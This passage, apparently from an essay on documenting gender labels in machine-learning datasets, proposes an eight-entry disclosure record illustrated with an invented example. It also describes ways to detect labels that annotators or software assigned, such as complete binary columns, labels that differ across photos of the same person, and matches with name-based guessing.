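- **When the answers applied.** People reported their pronouns "at the time of data capture", but they could submit photographs from as early as 2011. Someone who transitioned in 2018 and sent in a picture from 2014 may have given either their current pronouns or their earlier ones.
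- **How many people declined.** Hutiri and Hoag write that no information is missing from any entry, although people could decline to give their pronouns.

The terms of use forbid predicting the subjects' gender. Users may add their own annotations but must mark them as additions. This avoids a problem with older collections such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, to which outside researchers added gender labels. Someone who downloads such labels separately may find no explanation of them in the original documentation.

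FHIBE's images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000, not counting the work of 25 staff. Few dataset makers could afford that, but the part of FHIBE's datasheet about pronouns would fit on one page.

### A disclosure record

Dataset makers can disclose the essentials about their gender labels in eight entries. The middle column below shows an invented record for 5,000 photographs, and the last column gives, for each entry, a real case in which it would help.

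| Entry | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Perceived gender, from one photograph | Common Voice stores answers about "Sex or Gender" under "gender" |
| Who supplied the label | Three paid annotators per photograph | In 24 face databases, "56% female" could come from the subjects or from the makers |
| Wording | "What gender does this person appear to be?" | In the 2021 census of England and Wales, the wording itself caused errors |
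| Options | Woman, man, can't tell | Datasets with two options can't show how many non-binary people took part |
| Date | Photographs from 2019 to 2022, labels from March 2026 | FHIBE's photographs go back to 2011 |
| Who could overrule it | Nobody, though a checker could add a vote | MORPH's team settled 33 people's race entries without asking them |
| Missing and merged cases | 310 "can't tell", kept as a separate group; nothing merged | Common Voice's "other" group disappeared |
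| Validation result | 400 people asked, 150 replied, 141 labels matched | Readers could mistake Common Voice's "validated" clips for clips with checked gender labels |

In Common Voice, "validated" means that other volunteers agreed the recording matched the sentence, not that they checked the speaker's gender. If nobody has checked a gender label, the record should include that fact.

The validation entry needs all three numbers, because "94% accurate" covers only the 141 matches out of 150 replies and leaves out the 250 people who didn't answer. Dataset makers can't check self-identified labels against a better source, but they can report how many people confirmed or changed their answer when asked again.

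If annotators supplied the labels, readers may also want to know who the annotators were. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) reviewed 135 datasets of hateful and abusive text. Of these, 78 had no published information about their annotators' demographics, and only 33 had published information about their annotators' gender. In the COCO recount, the annotators' gender made almost no difference to the labels, but readers can check for such effects only when the information is published.

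Dataset makers who worry about participants' safety can disclose how they obtained gender labels without publishing anyone's label. Sheppard and colleagues warn that openly available recordings of queer voices could help someone build software that guesses who is gay or transgender. The creator of the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus, which has 14 speakers, therefore meets researchers to discuss their plans before releasing the recordings. Disclosing that the speakers described their gender in their own words puts none of them at risk. But in a group that small, even a count for each label could identify someone, so the makers may need to leave the counts out.

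The record describes the dataset as its makers released it. Anyone who merges categories, fills in blanks or drops people should add a dated entry to it. An audit that uses the data needs its own report.

### Spotting an undisclosed external label

When a dataset's makers have left no record of how its gender labels were assigned, the data may still contain clues. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 photographs of different people, collected from the web, and every photograph is labeled "male" or "female". Nobody could have asked all these people, so the labels almost certainly came from annotators or software.

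A gender column with no blanks can be a clue that the labels were not self-reported. If each person has a 1% chance of skipping the question, the chance that 1,000 people all answer it is about one in 23,000. Having no categories besides male and female can be another clue. Between 0.06% and 0.20% of adults in the British censuses described themselves as non-binary, so a group of 100,000 would be expected to include 60 to 200 such people.

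Neither clue is enough alone. A sign-up form that requires everyone to choose "male" or "female" also produces complete binary labels, and those are self-reports. The makers may have deleted anyone who left the gender question blank. The clues are convincing for scraped photographs because the makers never gave the people in them a form or had any contact with them. Even then, a researcher should check whether the website let people state their gender on a profile, as TalkLife does.

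Another check is to compare the labels on several photographs of the same person. If a woman is labeled "female" in six pictures and "male" in the two where she wears a hat, a person or a program labeled the pictures one at a time. If the label changes once, and all later pictures have the new label, the change might instead record a transition.

If a dataset includes names, a researcher can test whether its gender labels were guessed from them by running the names through a tool that does this and comparing the results for ambiguous names. If the tool is right 60% of the time on 300 such names, its guesses should match about 180 self-reported labels. If all 300 match, the labels probably came from that tool or one like it. The test works poorly on names such as Laura and Peter, because guesses and self-reports would agree on nearly all of them. Decimal values such as 0.93 in a gender column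 also suggest that software assigned the labels.

If a dataset doesn't disclose where its gender labels came from, a researcher can ask its makers. Fabris and colleagues contacted dataset creators and other knowledgeable people about the datasets in their survey and received feedback from 79. If nobody replies, an honest description would be "gender label of unknown source, probably assigned from photographs". The researcher can still use the label to study how the people in the pictures look to others, but shouldn't describe it as their gender identity.
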